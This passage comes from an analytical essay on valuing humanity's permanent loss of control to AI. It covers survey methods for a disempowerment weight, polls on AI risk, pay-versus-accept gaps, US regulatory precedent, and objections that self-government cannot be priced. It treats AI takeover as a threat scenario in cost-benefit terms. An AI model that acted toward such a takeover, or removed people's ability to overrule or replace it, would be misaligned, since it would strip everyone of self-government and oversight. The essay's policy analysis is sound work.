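Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, which may include happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he offers the calculation only as one component of a larger view. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world better, since most people already treat most technology as a black box.

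That reply answers only part of the objection as it applies to a takeover. Even if AI systems explained their decisions clearly to the woman in Lyon, she would still have no way to change them.

Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person might want an earlier one to save a parent. He thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out. That might be true for the timing of medical benefits, but if a parent and a child both want to stay self-governing, their wishes don't cancel out.

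Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint about preferences and adds that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, a model that adds up years of life does not describe the trades living people would make, and willingness to pay would give a different answer.

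A commenter tested how much concern for later generations would matter by rerunning the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the earlier example with a 20% starting risk, the best delay rose from eight months to about 11 years, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120. The delay is long because 10% of life expectancy in this model is 112 years. The rerun also concerns the risk that everyone dies, and people might sacrifice less to keep their descendants in control than to have descendants at all.

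Other commenters doubt that people care so much about the distant future. One cites falling birth rates, continued use of fossil fuels, and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most participants did not at first judge human extinction uniquely bad. Many more did when told that the future would otherwise be very good. Falling birth rates are also weak evidence about takeover, since people who choose not to have children can still care who governs other people's children.

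Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning this. Bostrom had answered a related complaint in the forum discussion by saying that an analyst can work out the consequences of a choice regardless of who should make it. That is true, but a permanent outcome is harder to consent to. Voters could not withdraw their consent after seeing how AI rule turned out, and people under 18, roughly 30% of those now alive, would not have had a vote even though they would live under AI rule longest.

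## Ways to measure the loss, and the case against pricing it

Prisoners, quiz players and voters comparing imaginary societies give only indirect evidence about λ. Researchers could instead describe a takeover to people and ask what they would risk or give up to avoid it. Health economists have asked such questions about illness for decades, and two of their methods don't involve money.

### Trading a takeover against death

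In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that might kill her. Suppose she can have life under AI rule for certain, or a gamble that kills her with probability p and otherwise gives her life under human control. The researcher varies p until she finds the two equally attractive. At that point

u_takeover = (1 − p) × u_alive + p × u_dead,

which makes p equal to λ as defined earlier. Someone who would run a risk of up to 5% therefore has a λ of 0.05.

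This version can't give a λ above 1. For someone who would rather die than live under a coerced takeover, the researcher makes death the certain outcome and offers a gamble with probability q of life under human control and probability 1 − q of the takeover. If she is indifferent between death and the gamble, λ is 1 ÷ (1 − q), so a q of one half gives a λ of 2.

A question for the comfortable case might read:

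> You must move permanently to one of two countries. In both, you would have the income, home and health care you have now, and your family and friends could live in either one, regardless of your choice. In the first, AI systems make all important public decisions. They treat people well, but no person or vote can ever overrule or replace them. In the second, people can vote out their government and change how it uses AI. Moving to the first country is safe, but moving to the second carries a risk of immediate, painless death. What is the highest risk you would accept to live in the second country?

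The question uses two countries so that her answer leaves out other people's losses. If her gamble freed everybody, she might accept a high risk as a sacrifice for her children, whose losses the analysis already counts. But because one country stays free, her answer also leaves out whatever she would mind about all of humanity losing control. A second version could have everyone face the same choice and the same risk.

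Suppose the answers came out as follows (the shares are invented):

| Highest risk of death accepted | Share of respondents | Contribution to average λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.0125 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Almost any | 5% | 0.05 |

The average λ is about 0.08, which is below the 0.12 the $400 billion programme needs to break even for Americans alone, but several times the 0.013 it needs worldwide. The median is zero, but cost-benefit analysis uses the average because it adds up everyone's losses. One respondent in twenty accounts for 60% of that average, so whether those people meant what they said would matter more than anything else in the survey.

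Some of the 60% may prefer AI rule, so they also need a follow-up question. If half of them would accept a 5% risk of death to get it, that half's λ is about −0.05, and the overall average falls to just under 0.07.

Many people dislike gambling with their lives at any odds, which pushes λ down. The time trade-off avoids this by having a respondent say how many years under human control would be as good as 40 years under AI rule. An answer of 36 gives a λ of 4 ÷ 40, or 0.10. But the four years she gives up come at the end of her life, and if she discounts the future at 3% a year, they are worth only about 5.5% of the total value of the 40 years.

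Choice experiments require easier judgements. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes how economists have used them to price freedom at work. Mas and Pallais offered job seekers two jobs at different wages, one with flexible hours and one without. Liang and colleagues offered gig workers a choice between a job with monitoring and one without. A survey about takeover could offer pairs of futures that differ in income, in whether people can replace the AI systems, and in the risk of an early death. If respondents disliked losing control as much as an extra four percentage points of immediate risk of death, λ would be about 0.04. Including the risk of death would give λ directly, without the conversion from dollars that the surveys on free elections required.

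### What pollsters have asked about AI

Polls on AI risk usually measure how likely people think a disaster is or what they want the government to do. In a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20% saw a significant risk. Nearly half wanted a pause in AI development, and 31% wanted development to continue. The survey came just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, which may have made respondents more worried.

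Some survey questions come closer to loss of control. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters polled in June wanted a guaranteed off switch. For the most advanced systems, 66% preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban, but 63% preferred a ban to no regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

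A person can want an off switch and still be unwilling to pay much for it. Change Research, a polling firm, at least included a tradeoff in its question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters in the firm's April 2026 survey would rather have stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. Researchers could put a price on that preference only if the question specified how much income or security Americans would lose by falling behind.

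*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a choice experiment on AI rules in seven countries, began by asking whether respondents' own country should help solve global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. This question is about giving up control to other people rather than to AI.

Other surveys measure how bad an outcome would be, but not on a scale that yields λ. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which experts and American voters rated 18 risks from advanced AI by likelihood, from 0 to 100%, and by impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An analyst can't tell whether an impact rated "major" is a tenth as bad as death or nine-tenths as bad. Asking respondents to rate their own death as well would have given the scale a fixed point.

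Surveys about extinction have the same gap. Across five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. In a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of US voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People can agree on that priority without agreeing on how much to spend.

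No published survey appears to have asked people to price a permanent loss of control that leaves them alive.

### Small risks, strange futures and free answers

A survey could find a price by asking people to vote on a tax. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes how Vossler and colleagues did this for water quality in 2023. American households voted on policies that would improve rivers and lakes in return for an annual tax for five years. Some policies covered the local watershed and others a region about 25 times larger. Varying the area lets researchers check whether people will pay more for a larger benefit.

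The amounts people say they would pay often barely rise with the size of the benefit. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Payments to reduce small risks of death also tend to rise much less than proportionally with the reduction.

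This could easily make an estimate of λ unreliable. Suppose a household of four would pay $200 a year for five years to cut the risk of a comfortable takeover by one percentage point. That is $250 a person, or $25,000 for each expected case of disempowerment. Dividing by a VSL of $10 million gives a λ of 0.0025. If the household would pay the same $200 to cut the risk by a tenth of a point, λ is 0.025, and the household's answer gives no reason to prefer either figure.

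Researchers could also ask respondents what they would pay to prevent AI deaths, then take the ratio of the two payments, which would cancel some errors. But a respondent who gives $200 to any good cause connected with AI would pay $200 for each, and the ratio would be 1. Insensitivity to size would then make a comfortable takeover look as bad as dying. The standard gamble is less prone to this problem because respondents choose the risk themselves, and it need not be tiny.

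Respondents also know that nobody will collect the money. Researchers who can sell the thing being valued can give people a reason to answer truthfully. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it got a subscription at that cost, and everyone else got nothing. Because the bid could not change the price, participants did best by stating what the subscription was worth to them. Nobody can sell one person an escape from a world takeover, so λ has to rest on hypothetical answers.

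Unfamiliarity may be the worst fault of the three. People have drunk or at least seen dirty water, but no one has lived under AI rule, and many respondents would rely on films to imagine it. Long interviews that present arguments from both sides would help. Surveys should also check for consistency, since anyone who rates the comfortable takeover as worse than the coerced one has probably misread the question.

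### Paying to keep control or being paid to lose it

A researcher who asks about money must also decide whether to ask what respondents would pay to avoid the loss or what they would accept to allow it. In Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a VSL of $10 million implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. Few people could find that sum at once, though spread over two decades it comes to around 5% of GDP a year. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Both figures come from models of what people should be willing to pay to avoid death, and payments this large soon reach the limit of what people have.

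Compensation has no such limit. The table applies the earlier utility function, with η = 2, to someone facing a certain, permanent takeover that leaves her consumption unchanged.

| λ | Most she would pay (share of consumption, for life) | Least she would accept (rise in consumption, for life) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 900% |
| 0.3 | 57% | No sum is enough |

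The gap opens because each extra dollar does her less good than the last, while each dollar she gives up hurts more. It nearly disappears for small risks. At a λ of 0.3, she would pay about 0.14% of her consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of takeover and would accept about the same amount to bear it, even though no sum would make her accept the takeover itself. Viscusi cites evidence of this for risks of death, where workers who moved to more dangerous jobs had about the same implied VSL as workers who moved to safer ones.

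In surveys and experiments, however, the gap often stays wide even when the stakes are small. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that, on average, people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay for it. The gap was widest for things people don't ordinarily buy. If a payment survey gave a λ of 0.02, a compensation survey with that sevenfold gap would give 0.14. The $400 billion programme would fail for Americans at 0.02 but pass at 0.14.

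Whether to measure willingness to accept compensation for the loss or willingness to pay to prevent it depends on who is entitled to control now. Someone who wants to buy a neighbour's garden must meet the neighbour's price, and it would be odd to ask what the neighbour would pay to keep it. Similarly, if humanity is entitled to run its own affairs, a company whose systems might end that should have to meet people's price for accepting the risk, so willingness to accept suits decisions about what to permit. Willingness to pay suits budgets, because a government that funds safety research has to raise the money from the same people it protects and can't collect more than they have.

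### Dignity in official guidance

Governments already have procedures for values that surveys measure badly. President Obama's Executive Order 13563, issued in January 2011, allows but does not require US agencies to consider values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", including human dignity and fairness. An agency that considers these values need only discuss them in words.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for regulatory analysis, recommends a threshold analysis when effects without a price are likely to be important. The agency calculates how large those effects would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, which is the logic of the break-even weight. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate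 the 2003 version.

The Department of Justice used both a price and a break-even threshold to assess its 2012 standards against rape in prison. It estimated what Americans would pay to prevent rape and, as Shulman and Thornley note, found that the figure justified the standards. The standards cost roughly $470 million a year, and the department calculated that they would break even if they spared fewer than 1% of the people sexually abused in custody each year. It listed gains in dignity and fairness separately, without a price.

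An agency could treat disempowerment the same way, but with much less evidence. The department had survey estimates of how many prisoners suffered abuse, whereas there is no comparable data on how often AI takeovers happen or whether any measure prevents them. Both λ and the reduction in risk are uncertain, so a threshold analysis has to state them together. If only American lives are counted, at $10 million each, the $400 billion programme breaks even by cutting the risk by 0.24 percentage points if λ is 0.05, or by 0.024 points if λ is 0.5.

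### Paying for a principle

Many people who would pay to prevent a takeover might be thinking less of their own lives than of what they believe humanity owes its descendants. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should count such payments. In their view, people have moral commitments to nature, foreigners and future generations, they lose welfare when others override those commitments, and the best measure of that loss is what they would pay to prevent it.

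Shulman and Thornley adopt the idea, which they call altruistic willingness to pay, and cite several American precedents. In a rule on access for disabled people, the Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Even a few pennies per person would have been enough to justify the rule. In 1989 a court struck down a federal measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they never expect to visit.

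One objection is that people who care about others care about what a policy costs them as well as how it benefits them. If Anna would pay to protect Ben's vote but also minds the tax Ben has to pay, counting only the first concern exaggerates how much she wants the policy. Shulman and Thornley accept this for people alive today, but reply that future generations will not pay the tax, so there is no concern about their costs to offset the concern for their benefits. Another objection is that charities should look after moral causes. They answer that people may be willing to give only if others must give too, and a tax, unlike a charity, can require that.

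The sums could be large enough to matter. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year so that people not yet born could govern themselves, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, or $16.5 billion over a decade, compared with the $10 billion at most that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI safety and governance. But the $5 would have to be what people would pay for the small reduction in risk that the money buys, and a careless survey would instead measure what they would pay to guarantee that future people could govern themselves.

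To be consistent, an analyst must also count the commitments of people who believe that AI systems deserve a share of control over the future. If they would pay to bring that about, the amount they would pay counts against preventing it.

### The case against a price

All these methods assume that people can put control on the same scale as life or money. Raz argued that some goods can't be compared in this way. Suppose a respondent cannot decide between life under AI rule and a 5% risk of death. If she valued the two exactly equally, she would choose the risk once it fell to 4%. If she still can't decide, the two weren't equal, and neither was better. The standard gamble still requires her to give a number, and the analyst will treat it as a measurement.

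Raz also thought that valuing some things properly involves refusing to trade them. A husband may be insulted if a stranger offers him money to leave his wife for a month, even if he would take a job that sent him abroad for just as long. Someone who puts a price on his wife's company has misunderstood marriage, and pricing humanity's self-government may show a similar misunderstanding of citizenship. Survey analysts often discard answers from people who reject the question, which excludes the respondents who think the loss is most serious.

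The law forbids people to sell some rights. A citizen may choose not to vote, but she may not sell her vote, even for far more than it is worth to her. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Agreeing to a permanent AI takeover would resemble that contract, except that it would also bind the children of those who agreed.

A project passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if the losers neither consent nor receive compensation. At a λ of 0.1 and the global average VSL, permanent disempowerment would cost everyone alive about $3,000 trillion in total. Taken literally, the test would approve a takeover that brought the AI's owners $3,001 trillion. People who think self-government is a right object to letting the test permit a takeover at all, so raising λ would not satisfy them.

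The last objection applies to control more than to any other good. Cost-benefit analysis gives weight to people's preferences because they are entitled to a say in what happens to them. After a takeover they would lose that say, and nobody would need to ask what they would pay for anything. The survey would treat the power to set prices as just another good to be priced. Voters can make officials revise a value for clean air that is too low, but they could not correct the same mistake about control if it led to control being lost.

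AI systems might even estimate the value of the loss. *Validity Without Ground Truth* gives the water survey to language models, telling each one to advise a household of four and vote yes or no on the tax. Agencies that lack the money for human surveys might be tempted to estimate λ the same way, but they would then be relying on AI systems to price the loss of human control to such systems.

### When a loss has no price

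Defenders of pricing usually reply that officials who refuse to price a loss tend to leave it out of their analysis. The 1982 rule on workplace hazard warnings nearly failed for this reason. According to Viscusi, the agency had used lost earnings and medical bills because it regarded the lives at stake as "too sacred to value". Shulman and Thornley also point out that American courts have struck down regulations for paying too little attention to costs and benefits. An agency that spent billions on preventing disempowerment and justified it only with an appeal to dignity would be taking a legal risk.

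This reply is strong when the question is how much to spend. A country can set a budget for guarding its ballot boxes without offering its elections for sale, and it must stop spending somewhere. The husband in Raz's example can likewise decide how much to spend on train fares to see his wife. A value can be incomparable without being infinite, and officials who refuse to name a figure still imply one when they set the budget.

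The case for using λ is weaker when the question is whether to let someone take control in exchange for benefits, because the objections about consent and rights then apply in full and λ doesn't resolve them. A government could use λ to decide how much to spend on prevention while refusing to permit a takeover for any gain. Many laws already work this way. Cities weigh the cost of policing against the harm of burglary, but a burglar is still guilty if he values the stolen television more than its owner does.

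The two uses are hard to separate when a regulator must decide whether to allow a new AI system that carries some risk of takeover. Refusing every system with any risk would rule out almost all of them, so the regulator has to accept some chance of the loss. It could let the public vote on a maximum risk and use λ only for choices below that limit. The vote would give people who reject pricing a way to say so, although someone would still have to estimate the risk.

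A bad price can also do more damage than no price. The first figures for a comfortable takeover would come from income, health and life satisfaction, and they would probably show a gain. A finance ministry that saw a blank might ask what belonged there, but it would have less reason to question a λ of −0.14. An analyst who has only those figures should publish them as the value of the material changes and include a blank line for lost control until someone has run the survey.
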